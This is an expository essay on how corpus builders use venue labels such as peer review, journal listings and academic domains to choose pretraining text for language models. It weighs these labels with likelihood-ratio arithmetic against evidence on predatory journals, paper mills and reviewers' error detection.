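# Venue labels as quality signals in the choice of pretraining text

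## How venue labels enter the choice of training text

A venue label is any fact about where a document appeared that people take as a sign of its quality. The most familiar labels come from scholarly publishing. They include peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript before a journal accepts it; an ISSN, the eight-digit number that identifies a serial publication; a listing in a database such as Scopus or the Directory of Open Access Journals; and hosting on a university's website. People who assemble training text for large language models also rely on these labels, occasionally through a written rule but more often by deciding that a whole archive of papers is good text.

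### Pretraining, the corpus and filtering

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of unstructured text, called the corpus. Nobody marks the text as true or false. Training adjusts the model's parameters to improve these predictions, and in the process the model learns grammar, style and much of what the text asserts. Recent corpora hold trillions of tokens.

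Most of a corpus usually comes from the web, and builders discard most of the raw web text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) divide the work into filtering and mixing in *Dolma*, which documents a three-trillion-token English corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. A filter needs a unit of text (a document, a paragraph, a sentence), a method for scoring it, and a policy for units that score badly. Mixing sets how much of each source goes in. A builder can repeat a favoured source or include only a small sample of a weak one. Language filtering and the removal of repeated paragraphs cut Dolma's web text from 175.1 to 27.7 terabytes before any quality rule ran.

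Soldaini and colleagues use the term "quality filter" with some reluctance. They argue that it misdescribes the result, because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". A venue label is a criterion of this kind, with the added peculiarity that somebody else applied it first and for another purpose. (Good language, teaching value, true claims and usefulness for training are also four different things, and a filter can favour one while doing nothing for the others.)

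Model builders want scholarly text partly for qualities that have little to do with whether a given paper is right. Kandpal and colleagues list technical terms, formal reasoning and the structure of long documents. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe an 825-gibibyte English corpus that the research group EleutherAI built from 22 sources. Its arXiv papers average 47 kibibytes and its PubMed Central articles 31, against about 4 for a web page. Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training text was mostly web pages and books, did poorly at predicting academic writing.

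### Taking a whole source on trust

The simplest way to use a venue label is to admit everything that carries it. In The Pile, 14.4% of the text comes from PubMed Central (a US government archive of biomedical articles), 9.0% from arXiv (a server where researchers post papers, mainly in mathematics, physics and computer science) and 3.1% from abstracts in the PubMed database, a little over a quarter in total. Gao and colleagues gave more weight to the sources they thought better, so one pass through The Pile includes each of these three sources twice and the filtered web pages once.

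The Pile's creators included arXiv in the hope that it would be "a source of high quality text and math knowledge". arXiv does not peer-review what it posts, but PubMed Central, which they also included, consists mostly of journal articles, so journals have reviewed most of it. However, an article may be there because the US National Institutes of Health has required its grantees to deposit their papers since 2008. A dataset builder who trusts both archives is relying on journal editors for PubMed Central and on the habits of a research community for arXiv.

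Dolma took its papers from peS2o, a collection of about 40 million open-access papers that its makers had already cleaned and formatted for language modelling, and Soldaini and colleagues used it "as-is". Papers make up just over 2% of the corpus. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) gives 57 billion tokens out of 2,668 billion, while Dolma's own documentation gives 70 billion out of 3,059 billion. The documents are the same, but the counts use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Soldaini and colleagues filtered other sources by popularity, dropping Reddit comments with fewer than three votes and code repositories with few or no stars, but they applied no comparable test to individual papers.

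The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text, reuses peS2o, PubMed Central and arXiv but keeps only the papers whose licences permit it. Its builders checked metadata closely for copyright, and left out OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of scholarly works, because they could not rely on its licence information. They deferred to others more readily on quality, for example by taking books from a directory of peer-reviewed titles "curated from trusted open-access publishers".

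This practice continues. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists peS2o and arXiv as separate sources in the training mix of OLMo 2, a later model from the Allen Institute, alongside web pages that a classifier ranked in the top tenth. More recently, Owusu (2026), in *Africa-Papers*, gathered 844,807 papers, about 10 billion tokens, to make up for the near absence of African scholarship from existing corpora. One of the four streams relies on a database listing and takes in every African journal in the Directory of Open Access Journals. These 944 journals from 31 countries, which Owusu describes as peer-reviewed, supplied 74,606 full texts. Another stream takes papers from OpenAlex that have an author at an African institution and a downloadable file. The pipeline then removes duplicates and checks that each file yields more than 150 characters of text.

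A directory listing is easy to check, and it admits the small regional journals that the corpus is meant to include and that a citation threshold would probably exclude. The drawback is that the quality of the selected text then depends on how well the directory vets its journals.

### Filtering on metadata

Galactica, a science model that Meta AI released in 2022, had a written rule. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, wanted to find out whether a small, deliberately chosen corpus could compete with a large uncurated one. Papers and abstracts supply 88 billion of its 106 billion tokens. arXiv and PubMed Central account for 58 billion of those. The explicit rules concern another source, the papers from Semantic Scholar (an academic search engine), whose full texts come to 18 billion tokens, and the paper's appendix states them:

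- The team ignored nine fields because of "quality concerns": psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology.
- It ignored journals with words like "law", "history", "politics", "business" or "religion".
- It ignored journals whose approximate impact factor was below 1, and papers not in English.

To approximate the impact factor, the team counted a journal's papers in the dataset, $N$, and the citations those papers had received, $C$. The threshold then amounts to

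$$\frac{C}{N} \geq 1.$$

A journal with 400 papers is excluded if it has 390 citations and included if it has 410. The published impact factor counts one year's citations to papers from the previous two years. The appendix mentions no such window, and without one a young journal is at a disadvantage because its papers have had less time to collect citations. Every paper in a journal also gets the same average, including papers that nobody has cited. Citation rates differ between fields, so a single cut-off is stricter for some than for others. Taylor and colleagues thought some of the constraints could probably be relaxed.

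On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the largest Galactica model beat DeepMind's general-purpose Chinchilla on the mathematical subjects, 41.3% to 35.7%. It trailed badly on jurisprudence (53.7% to 79.6%) and philosophy (54.7% to 79.4%). Taylor and colleagues attributed its weakness outside science and engineering to the difference in corpora. But the two corpora differ in nearly everything, so we cannot tell from these scores how much the journal rules contributed to that weakness.

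Smaller projects still use journal rankings to choose training text. Chebbi and Kolade (2025), in *Towards EnergyGPT*, adapted an existing open model to the energy sector by fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, and chose journals partly by citation-based indicators. About 40,000 papers make up 82.9% of the training mix. They removed publisher information from these papers and repaired conversion errors. They screened the text they took from The Pile more strictly, using a quality classifier, then deduplication, then a test of relevance to energy.

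A web address is also metadata. Taylor and colleagues drew up a list of academic domains, such as university websites, and took the PDFs they found there in a public web crawl, but this yielded only about 50,000 documents. The Allen Institute has since used academic addresses on a much larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Dolma 3, the successor to Dolma, replaced peS2o with PDFs from the institute's own crawler, which started mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. The crawl collected 238 million distinct PDFs. Language and spam checks and text extraction reduced these to 160 million, removing near-duplicates reduced them to 156 million, and a privacy filter reduced them to 148 million. Further rules dropped documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, leaving 108 million.

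None of these steps involves looking up a journal. The academic label applies to the sites where the crawler started, and because the crawler follows links, a given PDF may have come from a site with no academic standing. Even so, the PDFs are now a large part of the training text. They contribute 805 billion tokens to the final mix, more than ten times what papers contributed to Dolma.

| Corpus | Scholarly sources | Share of corpus | Figures from |
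|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | PubMed Central, arXiv, PubMed abstracts | 26.4% of bytes, after weighting | Gao and colleagues |
| Galactica | Papers and abstracts from eleven sources | 83.0% of 106 billion tokens | Taylor and colleagues |
| Dolma | peS2o | 2.1% of 2,668 billion tokens | Groeneveld and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 | Crawled academic PDFs, arXiv | 14.4% of 5.93 trillion tokens | *Olmo 3* |

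*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) names the Dolma 3 pools among its pretraining data, so the Allen Institute's choices about what to crawl can also affect models that other teams train.

### Labelled text as examples for a classifier

A venue label can also influence the choice of text indirectly, through a quality classifier, which is a small model that learns to score documents from examples of good text. If those examples come from prestigious venues, the classifier will favour pages that resemble them, wherever the pages appeared. In an early example from Galactica, Taylor and colleagues trained a classifier to spot scientific web pages from a "noisy" set of 600 domains, then manually reviewed the domains it picked and kept 200.

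A related method scores pages by how closely their wording resembles Wikipedia's. Soldaini and colleagues report that 21.9% of Dolma's web text fell in the most Wikipedia-like group, which builders often treat as "high quality". They preferred hand-written rules about features such as punctuation and repetition. They were surprised to find that applying those rules left the proportions of the Wikipedia-likeness groups unchanged, which suggests that the two methods detect different properties of a page, though both are called quality measures.

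Dolma 3's classifier learned from chat transcripts, instructions and plain-language answers to questions as positive examples, and from ordinary web pages as negatives. Current classifiers therefore don't necessarily learn mainly from scholarly text. *Olmo 3* reports using the classifier's scores on web pages. The academic PDFs got only a topic label.

Some teams now use a model to assess the text of each paper. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) still draws its candidates from arXiv, but uses a small model to discard clearly defective papers, which leaves 1.8 million for continued pretraining. A stronger model then scores those papers to select a smaller pool of 356,000.

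### The argument that the labels rest on

Corpus builders rarely spell out why a venue label should predict good training text. Written out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The label shows that somebody made a check.
2. That check separates better text from worse.
3. The separation survives the output of predatory journals, which take fees without providing the editorial checks they promise, and of paper mills, businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated papers.
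4. The quality that the check selects for is the quality that helps a model.

Some of the practices above fit the first premise only loosely. arXiv satisfies it only if "check" means something looser than peer review, and starting a crawl from academic addresses requires a looser meaning still. For predatory and paper-mill output, there is at least one direct measurement of a training corpus. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o holds about 12,200 retracted papers, 79% of which don't mention the retraction. That is about three in ten thousand of the corpus's roughly 40 million papers, so a builder could ignore them, but retractions include only the bad papers that journals have caught and withdrawn.

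The usefulness premise has the best evidence so far, but that evidence is about academic papers in general rather than venue labels. To set the proportions of Dolma 3, the Allen Institute trained many tiny models on different mixes, fitted a regression that predicts test performance from the mix, and chose the mix with the best predicted score. Academic PDFs went from 10.4% of the available text to 13.6% of the final mix. This is decent evidence that papers, as a kind of text, help a model on benchmarks, which here leaned towards science, mathematics and code. But the procedure varied sources and topics, and did not compare papers from listed journals with papers from unlisted ones. A venue label is worth using only if the listed papers do better in that comparison.

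A builder could also give up the first three premises and defend scholarly text on its form alone. *Olmo 3* keeps arXiv mainly because the files preserve LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. For teaching notation, a fabricated paper with well-formed equations would do about as well as an honest one. But pretraining also exposes the model to the paper's claims, so this defence works for a builder who cares about form and doesn't address what the model comes to believe.

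## What it means for a label to predict quality

"High-quality" is a standard term in work on pretraining data, but it has no settled definition. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) acknowledges this and lists Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed journal articles as the text people usually call high-quality. It helps to separate the kinds of quality before asking whether a venue label predicts them.

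### Four senses of quality

A document can be good in at least four ways:

- Its language is good if the text is grammatical, coherent and free of junk characters.
- It has teaching value if somebody who works through it learns something, for instance from an explanation or a worked example.
- It is true if its claims are correct and, where it reports a study, somebody did that study as described.
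- It is useful for training if a model trained with it does better on the builder's tests than a model trained without it.

Language, teaching value and truth are properties of the document. Its usefulness for training also depends on the size of the model, the rest of the corpus and the choice of test, so the same page can help one model and hinder another.

| Document | High on | Low on |
|---|---|---|
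| A clinical trial in fluent English with invented patients | Language | Truth |
| An accurate field report in a bad translation | Truth | Language |
| A polished press release | Language | Teaching value |
| A lucid lesson on how the planets circle the Earth | Teaching value | Truth |
| A table of tide times | Truth | Teaching value |
| The thousandth copy of a fine encyclopedia article | Language, teaching value, truth | Usefulness for training |
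| A web page with its words in random order | Usefulness for training, if the model is large | Language |

The shuffled web page comes from an experiment in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which added such pages to samples of raw web text and trained models of several sizes on the mixture. The smallest models got worse. Models with 330 million parameters, given enough training, mostly ended up predicting ordinary text better than models that had never seen the shuffled pages, probably because "France" and "Paris" still turn up together in a scrambled sentence. Mohri and colleagues also found that models trained on unfiltered web text eventually beat those trained on any of the five filtered versions they tried. They projected that this would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations for the whole web crawl, compared with roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$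 for the largest pretraining runs they could find estimates for, so filters still help at realistic amounts of computation. They single out fluent but false text, which looks identical to good data, as potentially harmful.

Attempts to score these qualities separately show that they are only loosely related. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four criteria and trained a small model to imitate its judgments. They then trained a series of new models, each on 30 billion tokens selected from 260 billion. Selecting by educational value improved results on ten test tasks by 1.8% on average, about as much as 50% more training would have. Selecting by writing style produced the model that best predicted unseen text, but hardly improved results on the tasks. The criterion for facts and trivia does not measure whether a text is true, since it also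 favours trivia about fictional worlds.

Teaching value is easy to confuse with style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information unchanged. All three educational-quality classifiers they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average, and 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing.

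Truth is the hardest of the four to score from the text alone. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, points out that quality as measured by automatic filters does not correspond to truthfulness. The scoring rubric in *CuraWeb* (2026) has nine dimensions, among them writing, coherence, knowledge, educational value and safety, but none is named for factual accuracy. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes factual accuracy among eleven scores that a GPT model assigned. Across 460,000 documents, most of the scores correlated only weakly with one another, and models trained on only the top-scoring text did worst, which He and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in that text. A grader that sees only the text can catch a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but it cannot find out whether the patients in a trial existed.

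The best argument for venue labels is that an editor or reviewer may have known something that isn't in the text. If so, the label adds information that reading the text can't provide.

### Labels that identify, certify or locate

Venue labels differ in what someone had to do to assign them. An ISSN only identifies a publication. According to ISSN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the number "has no signification in itself" and contains no information about a publication's origin or contents. Peer review and database listings are certifications, based on someone's examination and judgment. Peer reviewers examine the paper, whereas the people who approve a database listing examine the journal and may never have seen the paper.

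A web domain shows where a document is hosted, and domains can change hands. Abalkina (2023), in *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions*, describes fraudulent publishers who register the lapsed domains of legitimate journals and put up cloned sites.

Whether a label certifies quality is a separate question from whether it predicts quality. In a crawl of the whole web, pages from publications with an ISSN are probably better written than the rest, because periodicals are better written than spam. If every document in the pool is a journal article, nearly all of them come from publications with an ISSN, so having one doesn't help separate the good articles from the bad. Whether a label predicts quality therefore depends on the sense of quality and the pool of documents.

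### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic for this comes from medicine, where a doctor has to decide how much a test result should change a diagnosis. It rests on Bayes' theorem, which Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, date to 1763. Write $F$ for "this paper is fabricated", $S$ for "this paper is sound" and $L$ for "this paper carries the label". Then

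$$P(F \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(L)}.$$

In words, the chance that a labelled paper is fabricated equals the chance that a fabricated paper carries the label, times the share of fabricated papers in the pool, divided by the share of all papers that carry the label. Dividing this by the same formula for sound papers gives a version that is easier to use:

$$\frac{P(F \mid L)}{P(S \mid L)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(L \mid F)}{P(L \mid S)}.$$

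$P(F)$ is the base rate, the share of documents with fabrication, whatever their label. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it as the probability of a test result in a patient with the disorder divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it, and notes that it doesn't depend on how common the disorder is. Here the disorder is fabrication and the test result is the label. A ratio below 1 means the label is evidence against fabrication, a ratio of 1 means it is no evidence either way, and a ratio above 1 means it is evidence of fabrication.

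Suppose a builder has 1,000,000 papers, of which 3% are fabricated. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic, and "sound" means only that somebody did the work the paper reports.) Suppose 90% of sound papers carry the label, and 70% of fabricated ones do too. The pool holds 970,000 sound papers and 30,000 fabricated ones, so keeping only labelled papers leaves

$$873{,}000 + 21{,}000 = 894{,}000,$$

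of which 21,000, or 2.35%, are fabricated. The likelihood ratio is $0.70/0.90 \approx 0.78$. The builder has thrown away 97,000 sound papers to get rid of 9,000 fabricated ones.

In this example, 8.5% of unlabelled papers are fabricated, more than three times the rate among labelled papers, so the label is evidence of quality. Even so, removing the unlabelled papers barely improves the corpus, because fabricated papers were already rare and most of them had the label. The filter removes 10.8 sound papers for each fabricated one, so it helps only if one fabricated paper does more harm than 10.8 sound papers do good.

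Changing one or two numbers at a time shows what drives the result:

| Variation | Base rate | Sound papers with label | Fabricated papers with label | Likelihood ratio | Fabricated share after filtering | Sound papers lost per fabricated paper removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3% | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 2.35% | 10.8 |
| Label hard to fake | 3% | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.34% | 3.6 |
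| Nearly all sound papers have it | 3% | 99% | 70% | 0.71 | 2.14% | 1.1 |
| Rare, prestigious label | 3% | 10% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.31% | 29.4 |
| Dirtier pool | 30% | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 25.0% | 0.8 |
| Fakes carry it as often | 3% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 3.00% | 32.3 |

The prestigious label and the hard-to-fake one have almost the same likelihood ratio and leave almost equally clean corpora, but the prestigious one discards eight times as many sound papers for each fake it removes. That loss may not matter to a builder with more papers than the training budget can use, but it should matter a lot to one who is short of text or wants small regional journals in the corpus. In the pool with the higher share of fabricated papers, even a mediocre label is worth using, since it removes more fabricated papers than sound ones.

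### The same text under two labels

If the same manuscript appeared word for word in a famous journal and an obscure one, the two copies would be equally true and instructive, and a model would learn the same things from either. A filter that kept only one would be responding to something outside the text. A label therefore cannot itself make a document better, though revisions during peer review can improve the text. The label helps only as evidence of how somebody sorted the papers.

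Nearly identical papers sometimes appear in journals with different impact factors. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (Larivière and Gingras, 2009) identified 4,532 such pairs in the Web of Science by matching papers on title, first author and number of references. The copy in the higher-impact journal received 11.9 citations on average, and the other copy 6.33. The gap held in most of the natural and medical sciences, but not in mathematics. The average impact factor was 1.11 for the higher-impact journals and 0.47 for the others, so a cut-off at 1, like the approximate one used for Galactica, could include one copy of a text and exclude the other.

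Citations are a poor test of whether journal rankings work, because publication in a journal brings in some of the citations, but they are still of some use. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2019) compared citations to arXiv preprints before and after journal publication, and used a model to separate a journal's effect on citations from its selection of papers. High-impact journals did multiply citations. By the model's rough estimate, a physics paper with about 200 citations in *Nature* would have had fewer than 10 if it had stayed on arXiv. These journals also selected papers that would have been cited more anyway, and across fields and years this selection correlated slightly more with journal impact (0.54 on average) than the multiplier did (0.45). So high-impact journals do sort papers, at least in the physics and mathematics that dominate arXiv, but they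 sort by how much other researchers will cite a paper, and Traag's data can't establish how that relates to truth.

*Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* (2017) argues that, under some assumptions, a journal-level indicator is a better basis for assessing a single article than that article's citation count. This could be true if reviewers are good at sorting papers and citations are mostly luck, because the journal's average would then reflect the reviewers' judgment and smooth out the luck. Whether reviewers are that good is an empirical question.

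### A label that can be bought

If a fabricator can pay for the label, few fabricated papers will carry it while it costs more than it earns. As it gets cheaper, the percentage of fabricated papers that carry it climbs from the 70% in the example. At 90%, keeping only labelled papers shrinks the corpus by a tenth and leaves the fabricated share at 3%. The percentage can go higher still, because someone who sells fabricated papers may need the label more than an honest researcher does. At 95%, the same filter raises the fabricated share to 3.16%.

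When a journal is sold, the database listing it earned under its old editors also covers the new owners' papers until someone at the database notices. *Invasion of the journal snatchers* (Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar, 2025) traces a network of companies that has bought at least 36 journals since 2020, targeting titles listed in Scopus and Web of Science. Editors of Spanish journals reported opening offers of US$250,000 to US$350,000. The librarian Jeffrey Beall said of an earlier purchase that the company was "buying metrics and indexing". After its sale, one journal on tobacco regulation handled as many articles in two months as it previously had in two or three years, many of them unrelated to tobacco. Both databases later dropped the journal, and its old web address now hosts gambling content.

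The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he observed in 1975 that a pattern in the data tends to break down once somebody uses it to control something. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

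A venue label can become a worse signal of quality once people are rewarded for it. A database listing starts as a by-product of running a decent journal. Universities see the correlation and begin to reward researchers for publishing in listed journals. Researchers who would have published anywhere then need a listed journal, and people who sell publication have a reason to get a listing. The share of bad papers with the label goes up, and the research gets no better. *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level* (2020) describes an example. When Scopus removed dubious journals, their authors quickly moved to other listed journals that still counted as good, some possibly just as dubious. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018), an analysis of more than 120 million papers, concludes that citation-based measures have also become less reliable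 as researchers optimize for them.

Universities were rewarding venue labels long before anybody used them to choose pretraining text, so model builders did little to cause the gaming of these labels. The gaming does affect how builders can use them, however. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In "regressional" Goodhart, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly even if nobody cheats, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. Bayes' rule handles that case well, provided the rates at which good and bad papers receive the label stay the same. In "adversarial" Goodhart, people game the label and those rates change, so a likelihood ratio measured five years ago will probably overstate how strongly the label indicates quality today.

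### Good on average, poor on the worst cases

Suppose that, in the million-paper example, a tenth of the 970,000 sound papers are honest but careless. If 95% of the careful papers and 45% of the careless ones carry the label, the overall figure for sound papers is still 90%. Filtering on the label then halves the share of careless papers, from 9.7% to 4.9%, but reduces the share of fabricated papers by only about a fifth, as before. A builder who sampled the filtered corpus would correctly report that the average paper had improved, although most of the fabricated papers would still be there.

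The difference arises because fabricators write their papers to hide the problems from reviewers, while careless authors leave mistakes where reviewers can see them. Paper mills also exploit the fact that a label covers a whole journal. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) follows a Russia-based company that spread its papers so thinly that 98 legitimate journals had published just one each. An editor who sees a single such paper has nothing to compare it with, and one bad paper hardly changes a journal's average quality.

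Selecting text more strictly by venue label doesn't necessarily improve its quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing hard for a measure depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are common enough, optimizing harder can harm the goal. A fabricated trial in a respected journal is an example of a very large gap between label and quality.

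How much the remaining bad papers matter depends on what else the corpus contains on their subject. Mohri and colleagues give a simple model of this. Let $p$ be the share of correct text among the training documents that resemble a given question, and let $r$ be how often a filter passes wrong text relative to right text, which is the likelihood ratio again. Filtering then lowers the model's error on that question by

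$$-\log\bigl(p + (1-p)\,r\bigr).$$

With $p = 0.97$ and $r = 0.78$ the gain is about 0.007. With $p = 0.5$ the same label gives a gain of about 0.12, nearly eighteen times as much. For well-covered subjects the share of correct text may already be high. When Mohri and colleagues matched web pages to exam questions on religion, astronomy, biology and genetics, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. But a rare disease with four papers, two of them fabricated, has $p = 0.5$ even if the corpus as a whole is 97% sound. A label would help most there, but the filter might also drop both sound papers and keep a fabricated one, leaving the model worse off than with no filter.

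## What "peer-reviewed" shows about a paper

How much a label can help depends on how often bad papers get it. Researchers have measured this fairly directly for peer review by giving reviewers and journals papers with known faults.

### What reviewers and editors do

Journals differ in the details, but the process usually runs like this:

1. An editor looks over the submission and rejects it at once if it is off topic or plainly weak.
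2. The editor invites a few researchers in the field, commonly two or three, to read it. They are volunteers, and *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* notes that most have no training in reviewing.
3. Each reviewer writes a report on the methods, reasoning, originality and writing, and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection.
4. The editor weighs the reports and decides. If the decision is to revise, the authors send a new version with replies to the criticisms, and the reviewers may read it again.

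Machine-learning conferences do the same thing on a fixed schedule. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe running the 2021 edition of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers handled 9,122 submissions, authors had a week to reply to the first reviews, and the conference accepted 25.6% of the submissions.

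Reviewers work from the manuscript and don't normally rerun the analysis, inspect the raw data or contact the laboratory. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, an article on misreported statistics, points out that reviewers seldom have the data or the code, and wouldn't have time to use them. Reviewers will probably miss a relative risk of 1.07 misprinted as 1.70, unless it is the paper's main result. They can judge whether the experiment would support the conclusion, but they have to trust that it took place.

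Readers rarely see the reviews, because most journals keep them confidential. A corpus builder has to infer that a paper was reviewed from the journal's statement that it reviews what it publishes. That inference fails if the statement is false, as it is at some predatory journals. It can also fail at respectable journals, which print editorials and letters that no outside reviewer has read. Even among reviewed papers, one that three specialists examined closely gets the same label as one that a reviewer approved with little scrutiny. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, is unusual in publishing all its reviews. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found one from 2019 whose full text is "I will add it tomorrow" and which rates the paper just above the acceptance line.

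### How many planted errors reviewers find

One way to test reviewers is to plant errors in a manuscript and count how many they report. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) did this with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Two of the three groups of reviewers received training during the study, which made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

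An earlier test gave similar results. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and according to *The Peer Review Process* no reviewer found more than five. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but reviewers do no better on at least one kind of natural error. *Four Proposals* cites a study in which reviewers found a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

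These figures are for single reviewers. If three reviewers each caught 29% of the major errors independently, between them they would catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.29)^3 \approx 64\%.$$

The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are obvious to every reviewer and others to none. In all three BMJ papers, reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a method of assigning patients to treatments that favoured one group. Schroter and colleagues say that editors shouldn't expect reviewers to find errors about a study's context in particular.

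The BMJ study also contains good evidence in favour of the label. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers had noticed the biased randomization, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them. So although reviewers often miss serious flaws, they are more likely to vote against a paper when they see one, and a flawed paper has a worse chance of acceptance than a sound one.

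### The 2013 sting

Studies like the BMJ's start with a journal that has found competent reviewers. John Bohannon's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (Science, 2013) tested whether journals do so. He wrote a paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, then used a program to generate hundreds of versions with different molecules, lichens and cell lines, under invented authors at invented African institutions. The treated cells were in a solution containing a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, but the control cells were not. In a second experiment, on radiation, the control cells received no radiation. The first graph contradicted its own caption. Two groups of Harvard biologists read drafts and helped make the flaws obvious but dull.

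Bohannon then submitted one version to a single journal at each of 304 publishers of fee-charging open-access journals. Of these journals, 157 accepted the paper, 98 rejected it, and the other 49 were either defunct or still undecided when he published. About 60% of the 255 decisions came with no sign of peer review. That is fine for a rejection, since an editor may have seen the problems without help, but an acceptance with no sign of review probably means that nobody read the paper. Of the 106 journals that showed signs of review, 70% accepted the paper, and most of the comments were about layout, formatting and language. Only 36 submissions drew any comment on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

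The sample included publishers from the Directory of Open Access Journals and from Jeffrey Beall's list of suspected predatory publishers. Among those that reached a decision, 82% of the publishers on Beall's list and 45% of those in the directory accepted the paper. The sting had no comparison group of subscription journals. Bohannon agreed that this was a limitation in Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), and said that such journals take too long to reply. He told The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013) that he started with a list of every publisher that had a fee-charging open-access journal, then chose each publisher's journal whose scope best matched the paper. The results therefore count publishers, whereas a corpus contains articles. For example, *PLOS ONE* publishes a great many articles but counts as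 one rejection. It asked about the ethics of the cell experiments and rejected the paper on scientific grounds within two weeks.

The sting estimates one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, the chance that a journal accepts a badly flawed paper. The other is the chance that it accepts a sound paper, which can't be above 100%. For a single submission of a paper like Bohannon's, the ratio at publishers in the directory was therefore at least 0.45. Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, and if each has a 45% chance of accepting it, 83% of such papers will be in print after three attempts. The chance at a careful journal is much lower, but an author who keeps failing there can try a less careful one. A builder who accepts any peer-reviewed journal can still get a paper that other journals rejected.

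### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers could miss many individual errors and still tell good papers from bad ones by overall impression. But if so, two reviewers of the same paper should usually reach similar verdicts. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of this question, covering 19,443 manuscripts. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, written κ, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

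$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of manuscripts on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if they recommended at random, at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The average κ was 0.17, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.21. If two reviewers each recommend half of all manuscripts, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a κ of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5%. Large studies found less agreement than small ones, so the small ones probably overestimate it.

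Conference reviews give similar results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to check how often independent reviewers ranked pairs of papers the same way. They agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

However, κ can understate how well reviewers agree. Suppose each reviewer recommends revision for 90% of manuscripts. Chance agreement is then 82%, so reviewers who agree on 85% of manuscripts get a κ of only 0.17. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* makes a similar argument about a German medical journal. Measured with an alternative version of the statistic, the journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. Their recommendations were not associated with how often the articles were later cited.

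Journals also decide on more than one opinion, and averaging removes some of the noise. Where reviewers gave scores, Bornmann and colleagues put the reliability of a single reviewer at about 0.34, meaning that about a third of the variation in scores reflects something the reviewers agree on. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings, with $r$ for the reliability of one, gives

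$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r} = \frac{3 \times 0.34}{1 + 2 \times 0.34} \approx 0.61$$

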